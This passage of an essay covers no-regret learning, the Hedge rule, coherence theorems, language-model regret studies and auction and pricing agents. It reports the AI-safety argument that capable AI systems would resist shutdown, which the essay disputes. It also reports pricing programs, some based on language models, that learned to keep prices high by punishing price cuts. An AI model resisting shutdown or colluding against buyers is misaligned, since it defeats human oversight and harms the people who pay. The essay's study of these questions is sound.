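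The same kind of algorithm works here. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's total added risk is at most R for every way of assigning risks, its regret is at most (T + 1) × R. Such an agent must keep the situations it reaches close to the mentor's, whatever the rewards are. Its regret and the number of questions it asks then both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to constants and logarithms. In ten dimensions (n = 10), the leading term of the regret bound falls to 0.1 per round only after about 10^22 rounds.

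The algorithm also has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to recognising without error when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues call this a major open problem and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions, since the agent would no longer have to ask about every region of possible situations.

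## Whether a no-regret learner has preferences at all

Every loss counted so far used payoffs given by the game. In expected utility theory, we instead start from an agent's choices and ask whether one utility function and one set of probabilities could have produced them. Hedge is a convenient rule to test because its formula gives the chance of every choice after every history.

### Changing its mind

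Suppose Hedge has a learning rate of 0.5. Action A yields 1 and action B yields 0 for ten rounds, and then the payoffs swap for twenty rounds. After ten rounds, A leads by 10 points and Hedge plays it with probability 0.993. After thirty rounds, B leads by 10 points and Hedge plays A with probability 0.007.

A coherent agent would make the same switch, even though it looks like a reversed preference. Suppose a Bayesian believes that A wins each round with some fixed probability and has a uniform prior over that probability. After ten rounds she puts A's chance of winning the next one at 11/12, and after thirty rounds at 11/32. Her utility function stays the same, but her beliefs change, so she plays A at first and moves to B once B has won more often. Hedge's probability of A drops below one half at the same point.

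However, she would play A for certain after round 10, rather than play B with probability 0.7%, because an expected utility maximiser randomises only when she is indifferent. Hedge gives every action a positive probability after every history, so a prior that reproduces its behaviour must give all actions equal expected utility after every history.

An agent who is sure that fair coins settle the payoffs is always indifferent between the actions, so Hedge's choices are optimal under her prior. But so is any other choice, including always playing the action that is behind, so the prior doesn't explain why Hedge's probabilities are 0.993 and 0.007 in particular. The agent is also no longer indifferent when she knows the payoff table and one action is strictly dominated, because no beliefs can make payoffs of 0.4 and 0.5 equal.

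### Odds that depend on the menu, the horizon and the scale

An agent with informative beliefs would have to produce Hedge's odds across different situations. Suppose A's total is 50 points ahead of B's under full feedback. With the usual learning rate, √(8 ln K / T) for payoffs between 0 and 1, the odds of A over B are as follows:

| Situation | Learning rate | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions, 10,000 rounds | 0.0235 | 3.2 |
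| Ten actions, 10,000 rounds | 0.0429 | 8.6 |
| Two actions, 1,000,000 rounds | 0.00235 | 1.1 |
| Two actions, 10,000 rounds, every payoff doubled | 0.0235 | 10.5 |

The Bayesian who judges actions by their records would choose A over B in every row.

Adding eight actions to the menu raises the odds of A over B from 3.2 to 8.6, though the evidence about A and B is the same. The odds change because the usual learning rate rises with the number of actions, K. With a fixed learning rate, they would depend only on the gap between A and B. A remains more likely than B in both menus.

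An expected utility maximiser that sees every payoff, and whose choices don't affect later payoffs, has no reason to care how many rounds remain. Hedge, however, is nearly indifferent between A and B in the longer game.

**Scale.** Doubling every payoff doubles the lead to 100 points, which squares the odds. Expected utility theory treats the two sets of payoffs as the same preferences, just as it treats temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit as the same temperatures. (Hedge does pass half of this test, since adding a constant to every payoff leaves its odds unchanged.)

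Resetting the learning rate removes the effect of scale. Melo (2025), in *Learning in Random Utility Models via Online Decision Problems*, derives a rate inversely proportional to the largest possible payoff, so doubling the payoffs along with their limit leaves the odds at 3.2. But the odds then depend on the limit. If payoffs never exceed 1 but someone tells the learner that they might reach 2, the rate halves and the odds fall to 1.8, even though the higher limit gives no information about which action is better.

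### Mixing on purpose

Hedge also randomises for a reason that has no counterpart in expected utility theory. A mixture's expected payoff is the weighted average of its actions' expected payoffs, so some single action always does at least as well, and an expected utility maximiser never needs to randomise. A no-regret learner must randomise because an adversary could predict a deterministic rule's choices and exploit them.

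An exception arises when someone can predict the agent's deliberate choices but not her coin tosses. Tossing the coin is then a separate option with its own payoff, and she will take it if it is the best. Hedge randomises in every round, whether or not anyone is predicting it.

### What Hedge maximises

Hedge can still be described as a maximiser. In each round, it chooses the probabilities that maximise

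average past total + (1/η) × entropy,

where the average past total weights each action's total by its probability. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, a measure of how evenly the probabilities p are spread. With two actions it is 0 for a certain choice and 0.693 for an even one. In the game of 10,000 rounds, 1/η is 42.5. If A's total is 50 and B's is 0, three possible mixtures score as follows:

| Chance of A | Average past total | Entropy term | Sum |
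|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 76.4% (Hedge) | 38.2 | 23.2 | 61.4 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 29.4 | 54.4 |

This objective is consistent, but it isn't an expected utility, because the entropy term depends on the probabilities and not on anything the learner receives. The best mixture scores 61.4, while A alone scores 50 and B alone scores 0. This violates the independence axiom, under which a mixture can never rank above all of its components.

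A random-utility model, which economists use to describe people whose choices vary for no visible reason, gives the same probabilities. The model adds a random shock to each option's value, and the person picks the option with the highest sum. Hedge corresponds to independent shocks from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail, scaled by 1/η. Here the shocks have a standard deviation of about 54 points, slightly more than A's lead, so B has the higher sum in 24% of rounds. Hannan's 1957 rule also added random shocks to past totals, but drew them from a uniform distribution. Melo proves that for a broad class of shock distributions, maximising with shocks is equivalent to maximising with a deterministic extra term like entropy, and that the resulting learners are no-regret.

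On this reading, the learner has a complete and transitive ordering in every round but draws a new one each time. Someone who, on the same evidence, ranked A above B three times out of four and B above A otherwise would not have a fixed ordering.

Drawing the shocks only once makes the learner coherent. Suppose exactly one of two actions, A and B, pays 1 in each round. A Bayesian who believes that A's chance of winning is fixed but unknown may start with a bias, as if she had already seen A win h more times than B. She then plays A whenever A's lead plus h is positive. If h is drawn once from the distribution of the difference between two of Hedge's shocks, she plays A in any given round with the same probability as Hedge.

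Hedge plays as if it drew a bettor at random each round from a population of coherent bettors with different priors, and let her choose the action. Half of these bettors start with a bias of more than 47 points in one direction or the other. If the payoffs are fixed in advance, drawing one bettor at random and keeping her for the whole game gives the same expected regret as Hedge. But an opponent who reacts to her moves can work out her bias and then make her wrong in every round. Drawing a new bettor each round protects Hedge from this, but it also means that Hedge doesn't have a single prior.

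Random-utility models also have trouble with duplicate actions. If A and B have equal totals, Hedge plays each half the time. Adding an exact copy of B lowers A's probability to a third. An expected utility maximiser who is indifferent between A and B has no reason to play A less often when a copy of B is added.

Melo's version can put similar actions into a "nest", where their shocks are correlated. A parameter λ runs from 1 for independent shocks to nearly 0 for almost identical ones. With B and its copy in one nest, A's probability is 1/(1 + 2^λ), which is 48% at λ = 0.1. The regret bound rises by a factor of √(2/λ − 1). For three actions and 10,000 rounds, λ = 0.1 raises it from 148 to about 646. A designer who knows about an exact copy can delete it without losing anything, so nests are more useful for actions that are similar but not identical.

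### Inferring a bidder's value from low regret

Economists often infer bidders' preferences in an auction by assuming that each bidder has replied optimally to the others. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) instead assumed that each bidder has low external regret. They studied auctions for ads next to search results, where advertisers bid an amount per click, and asked what a click must be worth to an advertiser, given her bids.

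Suppose an advertiser's record shows 10 clicks and $5 in payments per 100 auctions. The observer knows the rules and the other bids, so he can also calculate what any fixed bid would have brought her:

| Bid | Clicks per 100 auctions | Cost per 100 auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Her actual bids | 10 | $5 |
| A lower fixed bid | 6 | $2 |
| A higher fixed bid | 12 | $8 |

The lower bid would have saved $3 and lost four clicks. If she doesn't regret passing it up, a click is worth at least 75 cents to her. The higher bid would have cost $3 more for two more clicks, so a click is worth at most $1.50. If the observer allows her a regret of 50 cents per 100 auctions, the range widens to between 62.5 cents and $1.75.

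The range can also be empty, so that no value makes her regret zero. If the higher bid would have cost only $6, a click would have to be worth at most 50 cents by one comparison and at least 75 cents by the other. The smallest possible regret is then 33 cents per 100 auctions, at a value of 67 cents per click. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applies the method to bidders in an experiment and uses the value with the smallest regret as its estimate.

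Nekipelov and colleagues prove that for any permitted regret, the values form a single interval like these. Their method needs little more data than one that assumes equilibrium. Ignoring constants, its error at a million auctions is about 2.4 times as large. In data from Microsoft's search advertising, they found that typical advertisers bid well below their inferred values, commonly by as much as 40%. In each account, some advertisements had almost no regret, but a larger share had substantial regret, which they interpret as a sign that the advertisers were still learning how to bid.

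The method assumes that a bidder's utility is value times clicks minus cost, and estimates only the value. Its only test of that assumption is how much regret remains under the best-fitting value. It also assumes that the value stays fixed. An advertiser whose value per click rose halfway through the data would show regret under any single value, much like one who was still learning. The method recovers nothing about her beliefs, because a bidder can have low regret without having beliefs. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) assumes more, because it infers values from the predictions of a specific learning algorithm, but this allows it to work with any auction format.

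Low regret can also leave a dislike undetected. In the coordination game, two players alternated between A⁻ and B⁻, the copies of A and B that penalise whoever plays them. An observer who saw only their moves and assumed no external regret could conclude that the penalty was at most half a point, but couldn't tell whether there was one. If he assumed that the players understood the game and maximised their payoffs, he would wrongly conclude that there was no penalty.

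### Does incoherence lead to dominated plans?

Hedge's choices, then, have no useful representation as expected utility maximisation. Whether this is a fault depends partly on a claim that writers on AI safety have made for about fifteen years: that there are "coherence theorems" showing that an agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow strategies dominated by another available strategy. They have used this claim to argue that capable AI systems would tend to become expected utility maximisers, and that such systems would probably resist being shut down.

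In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) denied that any theorem shows that agents who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. He reviewed the results people usually cite for this claim, including those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, doesn't establish what happens to an agent who violates its axioms.

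*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines a money-pump argument as one showing that otherwise rational agents who violate some requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what choices were coming. This definition already includes premises about how an otherwise rational agent plans and trades. *There are no coherence theorems* objects to calling the conclusions of such arguments theorems, since one can reject the premises.

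This matters most for completeness. Suppose a woman has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome. She prefers the Paris job to the same job with $1,000 less pay, but she has no preference between the lower-paid Paris job and the Rome job either. If she starts with the Paris job, she might swap it for the Rome job and then swap that for the lower-paid Paris job. Each swap seems acceptable, but she ends up $1,000 worse off than if she had done nothing.

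Thornley proposes a policy that prevents this, which is never to choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. After giving up the better Paris job, she refuses the worse one and stays in Rome. Her preferences are still incomplete, so she can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser, but she avoids the dominated result.

One of his critics pointed out that the policy gradually fills in the missing preferences. After giving up Paris, she behaves as if she ranked Rome above the worse Paris job, and each further refusal makes her look more like someone with complete preferences. Another noted that the policy uses memory, which takes resources, and that it protects her only if she can turn options down. It wouldn't protect a sheep from a wolf, for example, because the sheep can't refuse to be eaten.

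There is also a theorem that an agent with complete and transitive preferences who avoids dominated strategies must be representable as an expected utility maximiser, and Thornley agreed with this in discussion. So the disagreement is about whether an agent must have complete preferences, which is narrower than his title suggests. His policy is a good reason to doubt that it must, at least when the agent can remember past options and refuse later ones.

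*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a later forum post, turned the original claim into a precise conjecture and disproved it with a game. The player can pass, or bet by naming a whole number. She wins the bet if her number differs from a hidden one and loses if it matches. Passing isn't dominated, because any number she names might be the hidden one. But passing never maximises expected utility, because whatever her prior, the loss and the prize, some number is unlikely enough to match that betting on it is better than passing.

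The example needs an infinite supply of numbers. According to the post, the conjecture for single-turn games follows from the complete class theorem, a result in statistics. This must assume finitely many options or some similar restriction, since a player could also name the number in one turn. A commenter objected that refusing every bet just because losing is possible is a poor strategy, even if nothing dominates it. The post's author replied that calling a bet good already assumes probabilities, which a coherence theorem is supposed to establish.

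### Is Hedge itself a dominated plan?

If the learner knows nothing about the payoffs, Hedge is not dominated, and neither is any other rule. If independent fair coins determined every entry in the payoff table, every rule would have the same expected total. A rule that did at least as well as Hedge on every table, and better on some, would have a higher expected total, so no such rule exists. The same argument applies even to the rule that always plays the action with the lowest total so far. Avoiding dominated plans therefore rules out nothing for such a learner, so it can't be a reason to prefer coherence to Hedge.

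Knowledge changes this. If the learner knows that A always pays 0.1 more than B, always playing A dominates Hedge. Hedge has nothing like Thornley's policy, either. It can play A in one round and a strictly worse copy of A in the next, and only the growing gap between their totals makes this rarer. (A bookmaker can exploit this too.)

The learner's fault is therefore that it doesn't use what it knows. Deleting the dominated actions first fixes this, but the learner still won't have a fixed ordering of the remaining actions. The probabilities with which it chooses among them will still depend on K, T and the payoff limit, though no plan is sure to do better.

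### Savage's axioms and a tie with a better act

In a 2026 forum post, *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts EU Maxima*, Shuo Li argues that satisfying Savage's axioms doesn't guarantee that a coherent agent avoids dominated choices. The mathematics is joint work with Jingni Yang.

In Savage's theory, an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Suppose the state is a positive whole number, and the agent considers no number more likely than any other. Each number then has probability zero, because the same positive probability for every number would add up to more than 1. Yet some number is certain to occur. The theory permits this because it requires probabilities to add up only over finitely many events.

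A plain act pays $1, and an improved act pays $1 plus a bonus of 1/n dollars if the number is n. The improved act pays more in every state. For any number N, the bonus exceeds 1/N only if n is less than N, which has probability zero. The expected bonus is therefore at most 1/N for every N, so it is zero. The agent is indifferent between the two acts, and if they are her only options, taking the plain $1 maximises her expected utility.

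The general proof follows the same steps:

1. Under Savage's axioms, any event with positive probability can be split into two equally likely halves. A single state can't be split, so every single state has probability zero.
2. Find an event that has positive probability but consists of a countable list of pieces with probability zero.
3. Improve the outcome on every piece, by amounts whose utility shrinks to zero along the list.
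4. The improvements then add nothing to expected utility, by the argument above.

When the state space is countable, step 2 is correct and follows immediately, because the single states are the pieces and together they have probability 1. Wakker (1993), in *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundation of statistics, 1954*, confirms that Savage's theory allows a countable state space.

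When there are too many states to list, *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts EU Maxima* derives step 2 from the axiom of constructibility, an assumption that goes beyond the standard axioms of set theory. The proof sketch uses known theorems about very large infinite sets and appears sound, but the conclusion depends on that extra axiom. The post links to a shared file for the full proof and describes its implications for AI as "speculative".

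The basic result is much older. *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance* (Wakker 1993, *Review of Economic Studies*) gives an example of an agent who satisfies all of Savage's axioms and is willing to exchange an act for one that is certain to pay less. Li adds the claim that every probability of the kind Savage allows has this defect, assuming constructibility where needed.

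The axioms allow this even though two of them are about dominance. *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts Savage's proof that his third postulate, given the first two, is equivalent to a dominance principle, and describes the seventh as a stronger version of it. But the third postulate compares outcomes on events with positive probability, and no single number has positive probability. The seventh implies only that the improved act is at least as good as the plain one.

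Sources disagree on whether anyone could exploit the tie. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts EU Maxima* describes it as "Not a money pump", while Li writes elsewhere that a simple Dutch book is available, and Wakker agrees that one can make a book against the agent. Both descriptions are fair. A trader could offer to swap the improved act for the plain one for free, and the agent might accept because she is indifferent, which would make her certain to lose 1/n dollars. But she assigns probability zero to losing more than a cent, even if she makes the same swap a million times, and she would refuse to pay any fixed fee for the swap.

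*Savage Without Monotonicity*, an abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, uses the same construction and calls the result conditional. Any one of several restrictions blocks the result, such as adding dominance as an axiom or requiring probabilities to add up over infinite lists of events. If the number 1 had probability 1/2, the number 2 had probability 1/4, and so on, the bonus would be worth 69 cents and the agent would take the improved act.

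The result supports Thornley's narrower point that Savage's theorem doesn't by itself rule out dominated choices, but it doesn't help defend Hedge's early plays of a worse action. Wakker notes that under Savage's axioms, strict dominance holds for acts with finitely many outcomes. With K actions, T rounds and payoffs in whole cents, there are only finitely many outcomes, so the tie can't arise.

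## Language models and bidding software in repeated play

Hedge chooses its actions by a formula, so its losses over 10,000 rounds can be calculated. Nobody can do this calculation for a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and many software agents, so researchers have language models play games and measure the results. Programs that bid in auctions are easier to analyse because they are typically built around a regret-minimising rule.

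### Regret measured in language models

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) mainly tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral and Llama 3. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the results are historical. In each round, the model received a record of every action's losses so far and had to give a probability for each action. The prompt didn't mention regret or explain how to use the record.

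With two actions, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds on most sequences, and GPT-4 sometimes had less regret than a tuned version of Hedge. Results were similar when models played each other in six standard two-player games (20 runs each) and in 100 random games with three or four players. In 500-round runs, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the running totals and estimated the power of t at which regret grew. Hedge's bound grows with a power of 0.5, and a power of 1 means average regret never falls.

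| How the losses were generated | GPT-4o | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random numbers | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Bell-curve random numbers | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Steady upward or downward trend | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Regular waves | 0.28 | 0.24 |

If total regret grows as the number of rounds raised to the power 0.85, a hundredfold increase in rounds multiplies total regret by about 50 and only halves the average. Projecting that far from 500 rounds is also risky, since average regret could fall for 500 rounds and then level off above zero.

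GPT-4 did well on the alternating sequence that makes Follow the Leader fail, because it recognized the pattern. It did badly when Park and colleagues added noise to the pattern, and also when they chose the losses after seeing its probabilities. In the second test, the action with the higher probability had a loss of 10 and the other had a loss of 0. A player who puts 90% on one action in every round has an expected loss of 9 per round, while the better fixed action loses at most 5 per round on average. Hedge stays close to even odds and loses only slightly more than 5. In both tests, Park and colleagues couldn't rule out that GPT-4's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Regret that grows this way on even one loss sequence is enough to show that a rule isn't no-regret.

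They offer a tentative explanation for the good results. Suppose the training text contains people's noisy observations of how well actions did, followed by actions that suited the true payoffs. Then the best way to predict the next action is to add a random shock to each action's total payoff and pick the action with the highest result, much as Hannan's 1957 rule does. This remains a hypothesis because the companies haven't published their training data.

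### A model with fixed weights

Companies usually deploy a model with fixed weights, so it can learn about its opponent only from its context, the text it reads before each move. If every round starts a new context with the same prompt, the model learns nothing from earlier rounds and plays the same mix of actions each time. Suppose it always plays B, while A's payoff is always 0.1 higher. It then loses 0.1 per round forever, so it is not a no-regret learner. An opponent can also work out the mix and choose the best reply, as if the model had publicly committed to it.

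A longer context helps but is still limited. Suppose Hedge restarts every 500 rounds because its record holds only that many. If A's payoff is 0.1 higher than B's, Hedge loses about 6.5 points after each restart, or 13,000 over a million rounds, compared with 294 without restarts. With restarts, the average loss stays at about 0.013 points per round, however long the game lasts.

Written notes can get around this limit, since Hedge needs only one running total for each action. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, a 2026 paper, tested this on a task in which four experts make yes-or-no predictions and the model then makes its own. Without notes, DeepSeek-V3's regret was close to that of taking a majority vote or following the previous winner. A majority vote ignores the experts' records. If one expert is always right and the other three toss coins,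 the vote is right only about 69% of the time (with ties broken at random), so its regret is about 0.31 per round. When DeepSeek-V3 could write itself a short note after each round, it recorded how often each expert had been right, and its regret fell significantly. DeepSeek-V3 is an older model, and its successor V3.1 ranked ninth of twelve in a 2026 tournament described below.

A model given the information in notes may still not use it as Hedge would. One approach is to train models directly to reduce regret. Park and colleagues did this with small models, which then had sublinear regret on both of the sequences on which GPT-4 had failed. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the idea to swap regret in a very simple network. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that models explored too little in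 bandit problems and often failed to act on what they knew. Rewarding the models for good decisions during training made them explore more and act on their knowledge more often.

### How often models choose dominated actions

In a two-player game with two actions each and random payoffs, each player has a strictly dominated action half the time. A player who chooses by coin toss therefore picks a strictly dominated action a quarter of the time. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on all 144 games of this size in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. At least one player has a dominated action in 108 of them.

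In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, in repeated games with random payoffs against an opponent that chose its actions with fixed probabilities. The prompt gave the payoffs and the history of play, and the model had to answer with a single letter. Llama 3.1 70B closed 34.4% of the gap between random choice and the best reply to the opponent's true probabilities.

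That figure suggests that Llama often chose dominated actions, although it doesn't measure this directly. A player that avoided dominated actions and tossed a coin in the other games would close between 50% and 71% of the gap, depending on the opponent's odds. Llama must therefore have played dominated actions fairly often, or done worse than a coin toss in the games without one. In the sample prompt that Sobotka and colleagues print, action A yields 4.2 or 4.4 and action B yields 9.6 or 7.9, yet the history shows the player choosing A in rounds 2 and 8.

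Stronger models that can reason before they answer do much better. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, generated 50 new two-player card games with betting and ran a tournament of twelve models with 40,412 matches. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both from September 2026. They solved 27 of the games exactly and scored 66,306 decisions by ten models. A decision had zero regret if no other move would have earned more on average against an equilibrium opponent. (This is regret for one decision, not a total over many rounds.)

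A strictly dominated move always has positive regret by this measure, so the scores give an upper limit on how often models chose one. For GPT-6 Astra, 99.1% of decisions had zero regret, so at most 0.9% were dominated. The limits for the other models vary with the difficulty of the game:

| Models | Easiest third of games | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest group | at most 2% | at most 7% |
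| Weakest group | at most 11% | at most 31% |

The true rates of dominated moves are probably much lower, because a move can be a mistake without being dominated. The column for the hardest third covers only two of its 16 games because the others were too large to solve. Llama 3.3 70B, a close relative of the model Sobotka and colleagues tested, came last in the tournament by two chips per game.

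Training can also help models ignore dominated actions. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), researchers expanded games from three actions per player to twelve by adding actions that repeated elimination of dominated actions would remove. A model trained on solved games with two or three actions succeeded on 95% of the expanded games, but it failed when the added actions were random.

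### Opponents who hide their strategy or react

Shadarevian and colleagues also had models play against computer programs with fixed strategies. In some matches the model could read the program's strategy, and in others it couldn't. On five solved games, they scored each model's play from 0 for the worst possible reply to 1 for the best:

| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
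| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores above 1 are due to sampling error. The two stronger models could work out an almost perfect reply to a strategy they knew. When the strategy was hidden, they had little chance to discover it, because each match was a single deal and they had no memory of earlier matches.

Sobotka and colleagues studied repeated play with weaker models. They trained simple statistical tools to read a model's estimate of its opponent from its internal activity. Early in a game, these estimates changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires. By round 10, the correlation with the correct changes had fallen below half its initial value. The best reply to the model's own estimate would still have earned a higher payoff than its actual choices in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 also retained the opponent's first and latest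 moves more clearly than those in between. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an adversary could behave well at the start, cheat in the middle and behave well again at the end. The plan of 500 Ups and 500 Downs instead exploits a learner that counts every round equally.

An adaptive opponent can also exploit a model that doesn't randomise. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) uses a game in which Row earns k for playing Top against Left and 1 for Top against Right, while Bottom earns 1 against Left and 2 against Right. Column wants to avoid the outcomes Row prefers, so both need to randomise. In all 12 of its replies, the model Qwen3.8 calculated the correct equilibrium odds and then picked a single action. As Row it always played Top in the reasons given, and as Column it always played Right. If Row always plays Top, Column can always play Right, and Row earns 1 per round when Bottom would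 have earned 2. With k = 4, randomising correctly would guarantee Row an expected 1.75 per round.

In the card games, the strongest models also gave the same answer almost every time, so anyone with access to the same model could run it on the same record and predict its next move. In theory, this predictability exposes the model to the same loss as any deterministic rule, half a point per round. However, Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that a best response would gain only about 0.06 chips per deal against the top models, assuming the model plays its other moves as in equilibrium.

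Results from smaller studies of repeated games need careful interpretation. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, in 28 pairings. When the software couldn't read a model's answer, it recorded a default move as if the model had chosen it. As a result, the study had to withdraw several claims, including its entire description of how Kimi K2 plays.

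### Bidding agents and users who misreport

Advertisers often tell a program what a click is worth to them and let it bid. Kolumbus and Nisan ask whether advertisers should report that value truthfully. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a person who bids for herself can do no better than bid her true value. If two people value an item at 1 and 0.5 and bid those values, the first wins and pays 0.5.

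Kolumbus and Nisan simulated five million such auctions between two Hedge agents. The agent with the higher value won nearly every time but paid only about 0.27 on average. The price stays low because Hedge stops learning when all its options earn the same. Once the stronger agent always bids above 0.5, every bid by the weaker agent loses and earns 0. The weaker agent's totals then stop changing, so it keeps choosing bids from 0 to 0.5 with the probabilities it had reached. Neither agent has reason for regret. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the stronger agent's average price always ends up below the second price.

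Suppose a user values the item at 0.4 and her rival values it at 0.5. If she tells her agent the truth, it loses nearly every auction and she gains nothing. If she claims a value of 1, it wins nearly every auction at a price of about 0.27, and she gains about 0.13 each time. The seller gets less than the 0.4 it would have received from truthful bidders, and the item goes to the person who values it less.

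The gain depends on how the rival's agent learns. If the rival's bids are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, the exaggerating user earns 0.15 per auction. Always bidding her true value of 0.4 against the same bids would earn 0.16, because she would never pay more than the item is worth to her. But if she bid 0.4, the rival would win some auctions and learn to bid higher. The truthful bid is therefore better when measured by external regret, but exaggerating is better once the rival's learning is taken into account.

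In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, users can't gain by lying to their agents in this way. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based no-regret agents settle into a stable pattern, the agent with the higher value wins and pays approximately the second price. The no-regret property alone wouldn't ensure this. Suppose both users value the item at 1, and their agents always match each other's bids, cycling through 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. Each wins half the time and earns about 0.27 per round. The best fixed bids, just above 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73, would also earn about 0.27. So neither agent has regret, yet the seller receives an average of only 0.46 per round instead of about 1.

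Users can gain even more when two advertising slots are for sale and each winner pays her own bid. When the two users have equal values, the seller gets 33% of the total value in the Nash equilibrium and 31% when Hedge agents bid for truthful users. If the users choose their reports strategically, one exaggerates her value as much as possible, the other underreports hers somewhat, and the seller gets 11%. Kolumbus and Nisan note that sellers would probably lose less in real auctions with many advertisers whose values vary.

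### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can stay high without threats between sellers. Economists usually expect collusion to rely on threats, such as a price war against anyone who undercuts. In the basic model, two sellers with no costs offer the same product to a buyer who will pay up to 1. The cheaper seller makes the sale, so competition pushes the price towards zero. The first seller installs any no-regret pricing rule, and the second then chooses a pricing policy that earns it at least as much as random pricing would.

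For example, the second seller can draw its price at random each round so that the chance of a price above x is 0.368/x, for any x between 0.368 and 1. The first seller then faces these choices:

| First seller's price | Chance of making the sale | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 92% | 0.37 |
| 0.60 | 61% | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 46% | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.37 |

A small change in the odds makes a price of 0.99 strictly best, so a no-regret learner settles on it. The learner makes 37% of the sales, and the second seller makes the rest at an average price of about 0.58, so each earns about 0.37 per round. The buyer pays about 0.74 on average, compared with nearly zero under competition. The second seller makes no threats, because its prices don't depend on what the first seller does.

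Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that both sellers earn a constant share of the monopoly revenue whichever no-regret rule the first seller uses. The constants in their theorems are small, but their numerical evidence supports a figure of at least 2/e, about 0.74, as in the example. The buyer doesn't benefit if only the first seller has low swap regret. In that case, the second seller can play a fixed mix of prices such that neither seller would gain by switching to another algorithm.

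Whether prices become competitive depends on both sellers' rules. They do if both sellers have low swap regret and, in the basic model, also if both are mean-based no-regret learners. The second seller in the example has neither property. Against a rival that always charges 0.99, it could have earned 0.98 per round by always charging 0.98, so its external regret is about 0.61 per round. It doesn't do this because the first seller's rule would respond by cutting its price.

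Hartline therefore proposes that regulators define competitive behaviour as vanishing swap regret and check for it in sales data. This would catch the second seller without inspecting its program or finding a threat. However, the test could need too much data. With ten possible prices up to 1, each charged at least 1% of the time, a permitted regret of 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, Hartline's formula gives about two billion rounds, leaving out its unspecified constant. He also reports that a colluding seller can pass a test when the regulator doesn't know its costs, because high prices may look competitive for a seller with high costs.

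Hartline describes experiments by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high by punishing price cuts, though no one had programmed them to do so. Hartline also says Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in pricing programs based on language models.

### Which guarantees a capable agent needs

One view is that no-regret guarantees matter little for a very capable agent, because it can work out the right action directly. Parts of this argument come from different sources. Writers on AI safety who appeal to coherence theorems expect capable systems to avoid dominated strategies, although Thornley disputes that any theorem shows this. Sobotka and colleagues judge models by whether they form accurate beliefs about an opponent and choose the best reply, which doesn't require many trials. Plaut and colleagues argue that a low average loss is not enough when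 a mistake can be catastrophic.

Over 20 rounds, Hedge's regret bound is 2.6 points with two actions, or 13% of the most Hedge could earn, and 8.3 points with 1,000 actions, or 42%. An agent that makes only 20 important decisions therefore gets little protection from such a bound, even if all of them are reversible.

The other view is that every agent faces problems it can't solve by calculation. In some games, Nash equilibria are too hard to compute, and Hartline says that "if algorithms cannot find them, neither can individuals". A learning rule can still limit regret in such games. Oesterheld and colleagues make a similar argument about agents that must bet on facts they can't compute, and they designed their bounded inductive agents for that situation. However, *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025) notes that low swap regret is much harder to guarantee when there are very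 many actions.

Evidence from current models supports the first view for small games with known rules. In the 27 solved card games, the five strongest models broke even against equilibrium play, and GPT-6 Astra almost never made a serious mistake. None of these models needed thousands of rounds to learn which moves were bad. So a no-regret guarantee adds little protection against dominated actions for a model this strong if it knows the payoffs.

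The evidence is weaker for hidden opponents and large games. The strongest models scored well below a perfect reply when they couldn't see the opponent's program. They couldn't have identified the program by calculating more. They needed observations, and learning rules are useful here because they use them. Shadarevian and colleagues leave play over several deals to future work, so their tournament can't show whether the newest models would learn an opponent's strategy over time or let the opponent exploit them. The studies that follow models over many rounds use weaker models, which often failed to act on what they had learned.

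An agent that knows the payoffs can also combine the two approaches by deleting dominated actions before it starts learning. But 20 rounds would still be too few to learn a hidden opponent's strategy.
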